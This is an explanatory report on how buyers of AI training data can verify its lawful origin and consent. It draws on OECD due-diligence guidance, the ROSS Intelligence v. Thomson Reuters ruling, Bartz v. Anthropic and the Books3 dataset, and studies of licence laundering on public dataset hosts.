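# Verifying the Lawful Origin of AI Training Data Bought Through Contractors and Brokers

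## How training data is bought and what a buyer needs to verify

Training data is the text, speech, images, video and code from which an AI model learns. Developers collect some of it themselves, mostly with automated web crawlers, and get much of the rest through intermediaries. An intermediary is any party between the developer and the source, meaning whoever wrote the text, took the photograph or spoke into the microphone. Because developers seldom meet the source, they have only the files, a contract and the seller's word from which to work out two things. The first is whether the data has a lawful origin, which means that everyone along the way obtained it and passed it on without breaking copyright, contract, privacy or other law. The second is whether the people concerned agreed to the intended use. Either can be true without the other. For example, a woman may agree to read a novel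 aloud for a recording, and the recording may still infringe the novelist's copyright.

### How data reaches a developer

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that writes standards for governments and companies, mapped these routes in a 2025 policy paper, *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*. An extract printed by infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, separates data that developers collect directly from data that third parties provide. Third parties provide data by four main routes.

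When the data a developer needs does not yet exist, the developer hires a contractor, who recruits people to write, record or label material, sometimes through subcontractors who have no agreement with the developer. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) gives the example of Mercor, which connects AI labs with experts who produce specialised data and has about $450 million in annual recurring revenue. Buyers typically pay an hourly rate for the expert plus a platform surcharge.

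Buyers usually license existing material from a vendor, a company that holds data and sells access to it. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year. Smaller purchases are priced by the unit, with Oderinwale and Kazlauskas listing books at $5,000 a title and video at $1 to $4 a minute. Most such licences are non-exclusive, so vendors sell the same files to several buyers.

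A broker gathers datasets from other parties and sells them, either directly or through a marketplace. Some brokers are obscure, while others are old and well known, such as the credit bureau Experian, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists among commercial data providers. Reddit alleges in a lawsuit that many brokers scrape and sell its content on an "industrial" scale, in breach of its terms of service. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), several people have alleged that the leading AI labs buy from brokers, but the labs have not explicitly confirmed it. Brokers' data can come from unexpected places, including the old email of bankrupt companies.

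Finally, a developer can download a dataset for free from a public host, a site where anyone can upload or download files. No seller has promised anything about the data, so the developer has only the licence that the uploader chose to display. Restricted material can appear free to use because of licence laundering, in which people republish data without its original terms or with looser ones.

Nobody outside the trade knows how much data buyers get through each route. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly disclosed deals and found no published price for 57 of them. Purchases from small contractors and brokers are probably even harder to see.

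### One chain, four links

Suppose a developer wants ten thousand hours of ordinary conversation to train a voice assistant. A vendor offers recordings that meet this need, which it bought from a contractor that pays people through a phone app to call a friend and talk for half an hour.

| Link | What it has | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Their own words, and the consent screen that one or both of them tapped through | Who buys the recording later, and for what |
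| Contractor | User accounts, payment records, a consent log, the original audio | What the vendor's customers do with the audio; often, whether the friend on the line agreed |
| Vendor | Edited audio from several contractors, a spreadsheet of speaker codes, its purchase contracts | The speakers' names and the consent screens, unless the contractors hand them over |
| Developer | The delivered files, the spreadsheet, its contract with the vendor | Everyone before the vendor |

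The developer carries much of the legal risk but knows the least about where the data came from. Some information is missing for a good reason, because a contractor who replaces names with codes to protect the speakers' privacy also removes what a buyer would need to trace the data. Some vendors don't name their contractors because the developer might then go to them directly. Other information is lost through carelessness. Jia and colleagues point out that records of the licence, collection method and consent often get lost once somebody copies data from its original source.

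Buyers often can't use payment records to trace data back to the people who created it. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the original creators. In the other 17, intermediaries kept the proceeds, so no payment record connects the buyer to the creators.

A buyer would want a record of the data's provenance, which covers where the data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Chain of custody is a narrower record that documents only the sequence of holders through which goods or data pass from source to final buyer. A perfect chain of custody for the conversations would name the speakers, the contractor, the vendor and the developer in order, but it would not show whether the speakers had agreed to any of it.

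### What the buyer needs to know

A buyer of the conversations needs four facts:

1. who made the data or appears in it;
2. what permission those people gave;
3. whether that permission covers AI training and resale;
4. whether the delivered files are the ones they gave permission for.

The third depends on the scope of consent, meaning the uses, users and period that a person agreed to when giving data. A speaker who let the app keep her calls "to improve our service" may not have agreed to let an unrelated company build a synthetic voice from them.

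The developer cannot verify the data's origin, or permission to use it, by examining the files alone. Listening to a recorded call doesn't establish who the speakers are. The file's metadata may give a name, a date and a licence, but anyone can edit these, and the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) warns that metadata does not prove where a file came from. Permission is even harder to verify because it was given or refused outside the file, and a call recorded with consent can sound exactly like one taped in secret. If the vendor supplies a consent form, a court may still have to decide whether its wording covers training and resale. Even a genuine form may belong to other recordings. For example, a vendor with consent for 8,000 hours of recordings and an order for 10,000 could fill the gap with podcasts.

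Inspection can sometimes refute a seller. A watermark or a snatch of a radio jingle would do it. Silence on that score confirms nothing.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem legal opacity. A buyer cannot verify licensing rights, copyright clearance or valid consent by inspection alone, and may remain uncertain even after investigating. They also describe a verification paradox, in which a buyer cannot judge data without examining it, but a buyer who can examine it can also copy it, so sellers have reason to withhold the data until they are paid. A developer may therefore have to decide based on a sample chosen by the vendor.

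### Promises and checks

The buyer is left with other people's promises and checks on the people who make them. The terms for these are easy to confuse, but the example of the vendor selling conversations can help distinguish them.

An attestation is a signed statement, by a supplier or a third party, that stated facts about the data are true. For example, a vendor might sign a page stating that every speaker was an adult and agreed to AI training. An attestation's value depends heavily on how much it commits the signer to. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public bodies about their AI systems, quotes one vendor's assurance that its datasets were "collected and trained legally and exceeding industry best-practice standards". The study uses this answer to illustrate the lowest score on a three-point scale. The answer names no source, law or standard, so a buyer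 has nothing to check.

A warranty is a seller's contractual promise that a fact is true. If the contract includes the sentence about adult speakers and it is false, the developer can claim against the vendor for breach. An indemnity is the seller's promise to cover the buyer's losses from claims, such as a speaker's lawsuit against the developer. Lawyers like both because they give the vendor a motive to be careful. But neither requires the vendor to know how the data was collected. A vendor who has never seen a consent form can sign both and accept the risk of having to pay, and an indemnity from a company with no money is worthless. The speaker gains little from either, because her voice is already in the model by the time anyone makes a claim.

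Due diligence means the steps a buyer takes to find, assess and reduce the risk that what it buys has an unlawful origin. Here the developer must do this work. It asks which contractors supplied the recordings, reads the consent screen that speakers saw at the time, looks for lawsuits against the vendor and may decide not to buy. In some places the law requires part of this. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, says in *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) that anyone who reuses previously collected data for training must make additional checks, which depend on the source and how the data was first collected.

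An audit is an examination of records, sites or people to test whether a supplier's statements are true. An auditor might pick two hundred conversations at random, ask the contractor for the matching entries in its consent log, and call some of the speakers. Due diligence can include an audit, but it can also consist only of a questionnaire that the vendor fills in about itself.

Certification is a third party's finding that a product or company meets a published standard, usually shown by a label. For example, the vendor might display a badge for responsibly sourced speech. A developer who relies on the badge trusts the standard, the certifier and whatever audit the certifier did, and may not see how any of them works in practice. If the badge certifies the company, it also doesn't establish that this batch of conversations meets the standard.

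How much checking a developer will pay for depends on which liability rule applies when the checks fail. Under strict liability, a party is responsible for a harm however careful it was, so a developer that trained on secretly taped calls would have to pay even if it had audited the vendor and read every consent form. Under a due-care rule, a party is liable only if it took less care than a reasonable party would in the circumstances. The same developer would owe nothing if its checks met that standard, and the dispute would be about what a reasonable buyer checks.

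### The OECD's guidance on responsible AI

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026, is the most widely endorsed attempt to describe such checks. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's site. The OECD uses "due diligence" more broadly than a buyer's lawyer would, to mean the process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm that it or its business partners may do to other people, whether or not the company itself loses anything. The process has six steps, which apply to a purchase of data roughly as follows.

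1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems. This includes screening suppliers before they qualify to sell, and asking whether the company's own purchasing practices make good conduct harder for them.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms, the gravest and likeliest first. The OECD includes the sourcing of private data and intellectual property among the things to look at.
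3. Cease, prevent and mitigate those harms. A buyer can write conditions into supplier contracts, agree corrective plans with deadlines, reward good suppliers with longer contracts and, as a last resort, leave.
4. Track implementation and results, for instance through periodic reviews or third-party audits.
5. Communicate how the company has dealt with the harms, with due regard for commercial confidentiality.
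6. Provide for remedy, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

The OECD sorts companies into suppliers of inputs, companies that build and run AI systems, and users of those systems. Suppliers include data providers, annotators and those who create or curate datasets. The OECD expects suppliers to deal with harm that their own operations cause, which would cover a contractor who records people without asking. However, the tasks it sets out specifically for suppliers concern their customers. Suppliers should find out which clients develop AI, learn what they are building, and question the high-risk ones about their precautions. Developers should seek traceability when they source data from subcontractors, and should document data sources and collection methods where feasible.

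One of the OECD's scenarios resembles the case of the conversations. A company buys a dataset of skin-cancer images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from reviewing graphic pictures. The buyer did not cause or contribute to the harm, but the purchase makes the buyer "directly linked" to it, so the buyer should use its influence on the supplier. If the buyer keeps buying and does nothing, the link may become a contribution, and the OECD expects companies that contribute to a harm to help remedy it. This is a sensible way to grade responsibility along a supply chain, but the scenario covers only the workers who label the pictures and does not address whether the patients in them agreed to the sale.

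The OECD also advises companies to concentrate on "control points", which are similar to choke points, stages of a supply chain with so few firms that checking them covers most of the trade. Its examples include chipmakers and very large online platforms. Checking the platform could work for posts, since the platform knows its own account holders. There is no obvious control point for recorded conversations from scattered contractors. Some of the concentration in the public record is among buyers (OpenAI alone accounts for 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected), but the source is hardest to see from the buyer's end of the chain.

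The OECD guidance is voluntary. The OECD states that its recommendations are distinct from legal liability and that companies should not rely on them as a blueprint for legal compliance. National Contact Points, the offices that promote the OECD's broader guidelines for multinational companies, may draw on the guidance when considering alleged violations of those guidelines.

OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, called the OECD's guidance disappointing but useful. It welcomed the six-step approach and the emphasis on consulting the people affected. It mainly complained that the OECD did not list the many harms AI can do or work through examples of them. It also objected that the OECD passed over governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI, and did not spell out where other standards fall short on consultation and remedy. The OECD deliberately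 left out a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not become outdated, and the law firm Freshfields, in *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), presents this as a way to keep it usable across jurisdictions. For a buyer of training data, OECD Watch's argument is stronger, because a developer could follow all six steps and still not learn from them what a valid consent record for a voice recording looks like, or how many such records to check.

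## ROSS Intelligence: legal memos written by a contractor

A lawsuit has made ROSS Intelligence's purchase of training data public in unusual detail. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded the company to let lawyers search case law by asking questions in plain English. ROSS bought its training data from a contractor, whose staff took much of the wording from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. ROSS lost in September 2026, in the first AI training case decided by a US appeals court.

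### The order for 25,000 memos

Anyone in the United States may copy a judge's opinion, but that freedom does not extend to the material Westlaw's editors add, chiefly headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search, but to train its program it needed examples of legal questions with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor, according to the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

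ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal-research company, which brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global. The two companies wrote about 25,000 memos. According to an earlier opinion by the same judge, Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, ROSS paid over a million dollars for them, which works out to a little over $40 each.

Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The drafters graded each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, and every memo needed at least one of each. For example, a question about whether a landlord may keep a deposit might come with a passage that settles the point, one that mostly settles it, one about deposits in general and one about fences. ROSS converted the text into numbers and used them to train a machine-learning program to match questions with the passages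 that answer them. The program could then find passages for questions that no memo covered. ROSS used 80% of the memos for training and the other 20% to check the results.

Thinking up 25,000 questions is slow, and headnotes offered "an easy way" to frame them, according to the record quoted in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). LegalEase gave its drafters a guide to turning headnotes into questions, which told them not to simply paste the headnotes in. For a time, it also used a bot to scrape text. In the answers, the "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

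### How the court found the copying

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. Copying was hard to prove because a headnote and a memo question about the same opinion will share some of the opinion's words, which nobody owns. Each question therefore had to be compared with both the headnote and the opinion.

ROSS's own expert made the first comparison, pairing each question with the most similar headnote and each headnote with the most similar passage of an opinion, then scoring both pairs from one to five. In 2,830 instances, the question closely matched a headnote that was not itself a near-copy of the opinion. In 2023 Bibas did not think this was enough to decide the case without a jury. ROSS had evidence that 1,019 of the questions took their wording from the opinions, and Thomson Reuters had left another 1,623 of the headnotes off its list of what ROSS had copied.

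While preparing for the trial, Bibas changed his mind. He went through the batch one headnote at a time and ruled in February 2025 that ROSS had infringed 2,243 of them. He counted a headnote only if he thought no reasonable jury could disagree, and left the rest for trial. The real texts are under seal, so he invented an example. In it, the headnote begins "Originality, for copyright purposes, means that the work was independently created", and the memo question begins "Does originality for copyright purposes mean that the work was independently created". The judicial opinion that the headnote summarizes makes the same point in noticeably different words.

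### What the Third Circuit decided

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying was not fair use. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

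ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public opinions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the ruling, reports that the appeals judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could have had its questions written from the ten million opinions it already held, and "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Bibas had counted the amount taken in ROSS's favour because none of it reached the public, but the appeals judges treated each headnote as a complete work and counted the amount against ROSS.

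The ruling does not settle when a developer is legally responsible for what its contractors do. On appeal, ROSS did not contest that the acts of LegalEase and Morae Global were attributable to it, or that they had copied headnotes, so the judges took both points as given. They also did not decide whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word. The ruling could still change. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

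The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that speaks for authors who want their work widely read, thinks both courts were wrong on the first question, whether copyright protects the headnotes. In Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a response to the trial court's ruling, the group argued that the headnotes it could see were copied or lightly paraphrased from opinions. It relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express the fact or idea in it. Bibas had rejected this argument, reasoning that there are many ways to state a point of law. The group supported ROSS on appeal and, after ROSS lost, repeated its criticism in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

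The objection is weaker for these 2,243 headnotes than for headnotes in general, because Bibas picked ones whose wording differed from the opinion's, so each point had at least two possible wordings. But two wordings don't rule out merger, which can apply when there are only a few. Checking a contractor more carefully can't settle this kind of dispute, so a buyer can only assume that the copied text is protected.

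Both courts also stressed that ROSS's program was not generative AI. It only returned passages that judges had already written. Thomson Reuters made the same point in its brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. So the ruling does not decide whether a chatbot's developer may train on copyrighted text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California judge had already found in 2025 that training a generative model on books was fair use. Copyright lawyers still expect the Third Circuit's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases very soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. That worry seems best founded for a developer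 whose chatbot offers the same service as the people whose text it was trained on.

### Why good faith is no defence

US copyright law imposes strict liability. The owner must show that it holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected material, but not that the defendant knew the copying was infringing. ROSS put the memos on a server, copied them into its machine-learning system, sent another copy to a second server and made more on employees' computers. Bibas explained in 2023 that each of these copies would infringe if the memos themselves were unauthorised copies of protected text. On this theory, it does not matter who wrote the memos or what ROSS believed about them. A future buyer that does contest responsibility for its contractor may therefore gain little by winning the point, because it will still have made its own copies.

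A buyer's knowledge matters when the copyright owner wants to hold it liable for the contractor's copying. Contributory liability requires that the buyer knew of the infringement and encouraged or materially helped it. Vicarious liability requires that the buyer could control the infringement and had a financial interest in it. Bibas left both forms of liability for a jury to decide.

Damages can be lower if the infringement was innocent. A US copyright owner can usually choose statutory damages instead of proving its losses, and these normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing. Bibas rejected ROSS's claim of innocence because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice. This is hard on data buyers, who may see only the contractor's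 version, without the notice. The statute refers to a notice on copies to which the defendant "had access", so a buyer who never had access to the original might still have an argument. That argument would have been difficult for ROSS to make, since LegalEase had also sent it 500 opinions with Westlaw's annotations attached.

Contracts do not solve the problem either, because a warranty or indemnity binds only the companies that sign it, and the rights holder is not one of them. If LegalEase had warranted that every question was original, Thomson Reuters could still have sued ROSS for the full amount, and ROSS could then have tried to recover the money from LegalEase. The warranty might have helped ROSS argue that it had no reason to suspect copying, but it would not have made the copying lawful, because LegalEase had no right to copy the headnotes and so none to pass on. An indemnity that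 paid only at the end of the case would also have come too late. ROSS closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal was over.

### What ROSS knew and what it could have checked

ROSS knew about Westlaw's terms and was not simply misled by its contractor. Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence, an investor had sent it Westlaw's terms and conditions, and its executives had discussed particular clauses by email. According to Brinsa, the appeals judges recount in a footnote that ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after hearing that this broke the terms, and that one employee asked for an account while posing as a solo practitioner. The judges said this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith matters to fair use.

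It is less clear whether ROSS knew about the copying. In 2023, Bibas saw strong evidence that ROSS knew LegalEase was using Westlaw, but lawyers routinely use Westlaw for research without infringing copyright. ROSS had evidence that it never specifically told LegalEase to use Westlaw, and that LegalEase was secretive and resisted supervision. Thomson Reuters had testimony that ROSS dictated how LegalEase worked, and no jury has resolved the conflict.

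The easiest check would have been to ask LegalEase for its drafting instructions. Its guide showed drafters how to turn headnotes into questions, so anyone who read it carefully would have learned where the questions came from. But the guide also told drafters not to copy and paste, which might have reassured a hurried reader.

Comparing the memo questions with Westlaw's headnotes would have shown whether the drafters followed their instructions. A small sample would have been enough. The 2,243 questions that Bibas identified make up about 9% of the memos, so a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them only about 6 times in 100, and a sample of 100 almost never. But ROSS had no licence to look up the headnotes, so it would have needed an outside lawyer whose Westlaw subscription allowed the work. Comparing the questions with ROSS's own stock of opinions would not have helped much,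 because a question that a lawyer wrote from scratch would also differ from the opinion.

The contractor's account logs might have revealed other breaches. Thomson Reuters accuses LegalEase of running a bot on Westlaw and sharing passwords, both of which Westlaw's terms prohibit, and heavy automated traffic from a few accounts should stand out in a log. But logs record only that someone opened a headnote, and Bibas noted in 2025 that access alone does not prove copying. ROSS would also have needed a contractual right to see the logs of both LegalEase and Morae Global, which a secretive contractor may refuse to grant.

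### Work from past jobs

A similar problem surfaced in January 2026 at OpenAI, a much larger buyer. WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* reported that OpenAI was asking contractors for real work from their current and previous jobs, citing records from OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, says OpenAI wanted the files themselves instead of summaries, including Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories. The reports differ on the purpose, but OpenAI has to copy the files in either case. WIRED describes a project to evaluate models by comparing them with human work, whereas Storyboard18 and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* mention training.

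OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading files, and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to do it. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) said the company was "putting itself at great risk" with this approach. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, so a contractor who uploads a slide deck from a past job often has no right to license it. Scrubbing the file does not change who owns it, and can delete the names a buyer would need to identify the owner.

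None of the reports establishes that a contractor uploaded something unlawfully. But OpenAI would find it harder than ROSS to discover such a file, because any subscriber could check material against Westlaw's headnotes, while a company's internal spreadsheets are usually only on its own servers. Confidential files also raise questions of trade-secret law, under which it does matter what the buyer knew or had reason to know. A developer that asks for documents from people's old jobs would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect confidential ones.

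A developer could require the employer's written permission for each file, but many employers would refuse. It could also pay contractors to produce new documents, but these would be less realistic and cost more. Bibas similarly wrote in 2025 that ROSS could have created the material itself or hired LegalEase to do so without infringing.

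## Books3 and public datasets with unreliable licence labels

ROSS could question the company that wrote its memos, but a developer that downloads a free dataset may not know who uploaded it and has little to rely on except the licence label. Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulated under a licence meant for free software, is the best-known case of a worthless label.

### From a pirate library to commercial models

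Books3 contained the text of 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset carried an MIT label. The MIT licence, which programmers use to share their own code, lets anyone copy, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Whoever put the label on Books3 did not own the copyright in the books, so they had no right to license them.

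The research group EleutherAI then included Books3 in The Pile, a much larger text dataset that anyone could download. Jewitt and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude, LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models that commercial developers trained on the books. The developers released these models under their own terms, so users would not have seen even the false label. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance forced Books3's withdrawal, but this did not remove the copies people already had.

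Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021 knowing that it came from unauthorised copies, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). A developer who trusted the dataset's licence label could have discovered the problem in minutes, because most of the filenames identified the book inside. One of the books was *The Lost Night*, a novel that Andrea Bartz had published only two years before the download.

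### What Bartz v. Anthropic decided

Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. After downloading Books3, the company had downloaded at least five million books from a second pirate library, LibGen, and two million from a third, PiLiMi. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. It stored the pirated and scanned copies in a central library, and its engineers chose subsets to train different models.

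Judge William Alsup assessed each kind of copying separately, rejecting Anthropic's argument that the single purpose of training excused every copy. He held that training was fair use because the models learned from the books to write something new, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. The pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had built it to avoid paying for books it could have bought, and kept the files even after deciding not to train on them.

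This leaves open what happens to a developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and immediately deletes it. Alsup thought such copying was "inherently, irredeemably infringing" when the book was available to buy, but said he did not need to decide the case on that basis. He also said that Anthropic's bad faith was not the reason it lost, because fair use depends on what someone does with a copy. A developer misled by a false label might therefore owe less in damages because it acted honestly, as ROSS could have, but its honesty would not obviously excuse the copying.

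Alsup distinguished the trial ruling against ROSS because ROSS had built a competing search tool that generated no new text. His own ruling is one trial judge's decision, and Anthropic settled before an appeals court could review it.

### The settlement and the missing Books3 authors

Authors whose books were only in Books3 got nothing from the settlement. Judge Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi to sue as a group, but refused to allow a group for Books3. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues that listed titles, authors and ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published books. Books3 had fewer such details and more incomplete files, and Alsup concluded that working out the titles and authors "would be too problematic". The poor records therefore helped the developer,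 because the owners can still sue individually but few would sue an AI company over a single book.

Alsup has since retired, and his successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum. AP (2026) reported that a lawyer for the authors called it the largest known copyright recovery in history. The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, partly because the libraries held duplicates and partly because books needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, as well as a timely US copyright registration, to qualify.

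Jewitt and colleagues present the $1.5 billion settlement as the cost of Books3's false label. This overstates the connection, since the payments are for books in the other two libraries, neither of which was presented as licensed. The settlement better shows how much acquiring data unlawfully can cost, even when a court accepts the training itself.

Anthropic must destroy the class members' pirated books but can keep its models. Some authors had asked for the models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic also stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially, but the statement does not mention Books3. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on parts of all three collections, and complained that the company resisted putting on record which copies it had used. A customer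 is unlikely to find out what went into a model more easily than a federal judge did.

The authors gave up only their claims over past copying. They can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement does not protect anyone else who copied the same files.

### The first large audit of dataset licences

Researchers had begun to measure the problem before Bartz sued. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. It warned of a "crisis in license laundering", and the later studies build on it.

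The team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers gathered every licence reported for each dataset. They then looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself, and compared it with the labels on GitHub (where programmers share code), Hugging Face (the main public host of AI models and datasets) and Papers with Code (an index of research). About 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on each site. The team searched papers and repositories and cut the share without a licence to 31%. They judged the label too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub and 27% on Hugging Face, often because somebody had mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

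Those percentages include datasets with a restrictive licence for which Hugging Face listed no licence. A careful buyer should stop when the licence is missing, but could go ahead if the site wrongly shows a permissive one. The creators had restricted 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face displayed a licence allowing commercial use for 122 of these (28%) and no licence for another 217.

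Researchers disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that creators who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk the developer will accept. Jewitt and colleagues reply, correctly, that copyright applies by default, and conclude that no licence means no permission. The first view has some force against objections from someone who posted a training dataset on a public host, since that person presumably expected people to train on it. But it doesn't answer objections from the people who wrote the text, who may not have posted it.

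The 2023 audit has a similar gap. It traced each licence to the dataset's creators and assumed they had the right to grant it, though the team acknowledged that this would depend on where the data came from. If the person who assembled Books3 had also chosen the MIT label, the audit would have recorded the label as correct.

### Permissive labels without the licence text

Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, allow almost any use if people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked in February whether datasets with permissive labels include these. They ran a scanner over the files most likely to contain the licence text in 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences. The scanner found the full text in 36 datasets, and the other 96.5% had only the label.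 Only 23 datasets had both the text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

Software developers do much better. Of 16,408 applications on GitHub with the same kinds of label, 74% had both. One likely reason is that GitHub users usually put the licence in its own file, while Hugging Face users enter it as a field on a description page. Large organisations on Hugging Face were no more careful than amateurs. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, 7 were complete.

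Jewitt and colleagues argue that a user who cannot pass on the missing text may lose the licence's permission and be subject to ordinary copyright. That is possible, but a creator who meant to give data away is unlikely to sue over a file they forgot to include. The missing copyright notice probably matters more to a buyer, because it would name someone to ask. Even complete paperwork would not establish lawful origin, since anyone could have added the MIT licence text to Books3.

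### Following licences through 232,270 chains

*Don't Trust the Label*, a July 2026 study by largely the same team, covers Books3. It measures what happens to licences as data moves from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to an application that uses the model.

The team built these chains by reading the training datasets listed on models' Hugging Face pages and searching GitHub for applications that use the models. They analysed the code to confirm that each application loads the model, and used a scanner to identify its licence. This produced 294,012 candidate chains. They dropped chains in which no application used the model directly, and then those with a licence they could not classify. The remaining 232,270 chains connect 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

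The team sorted the licences into seven categories according to what they require. One category, "unknown", covers missing labels and uninformative ones such as "other". They then counted two kinds of licence laundering:

- **Unknown laundering:** something with no declared licence acquires a definite one further down the chain. For example, a developer trains on an unlicensed dataset and labels the model Apache-2.0, another permissive licence.
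- **Category laundering:** one kind of licence replaces another. For example, a developer trains on a dataset that forbids commercial use and gives the model a licence that allows it.

In 62.3% of the chains, the dataset, the model or the application had no declared licence. Not all of these chains involve laundering, because the application may be the only part without a declared licence. In 91,067 chains, or 39%, a dataset or model with no declared licence was used to make a model or application with a definite one.

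The team looked for category laundering in the 87,639 chains with a licence at every stage. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every restrictive category survived less than 7% of the time. One restrictive category, share-alike, requires anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same terms. It survived in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. When a restriction disappeared, a permissive licence usually took its place.

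Habit could explain much of the gap, so it may not show that people respect permissive licences and ignore the rest. A developer who labels everything MIT without looking upstream will appear to preserve every permissive licence and will lose all the others. A buyer can therefore infer little from the 95.1% about how carefully anyone checked.

The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of unknown laundering, meaning links in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled pictures, reaches 1,709 applications, and The Pile reaches 2,139. One careful investigation of The Pile would help thousands of developers, but it would be a huge job because its compilers did not write the text and someone would have to trace the people who did.

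### One model and its 21 datasets

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so a program can find sentences with similar meanings. Its licence label on Hugging Face is Apache-2.0, and Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications that use it. A company that wanted to use it in a commercial search product would see no licensing problem.

The model's publisher also lists 21 training datasets, and the company could look up each one. Nine have no declared licence, so their creators have not stated any permission to use them, and releasing the model under Apache-2.0 is unknown laundering of these nine. Another three have share-alike terms, and replacing those terms with Apache-2.0, as the publisher did, is category laundering. Jewitt and colleagues raise no objection to the remaining nine. The company can now ask up to nine creators for permission, and ask its lawyers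 whether a model counts as an adaptation of the text it was trained on.

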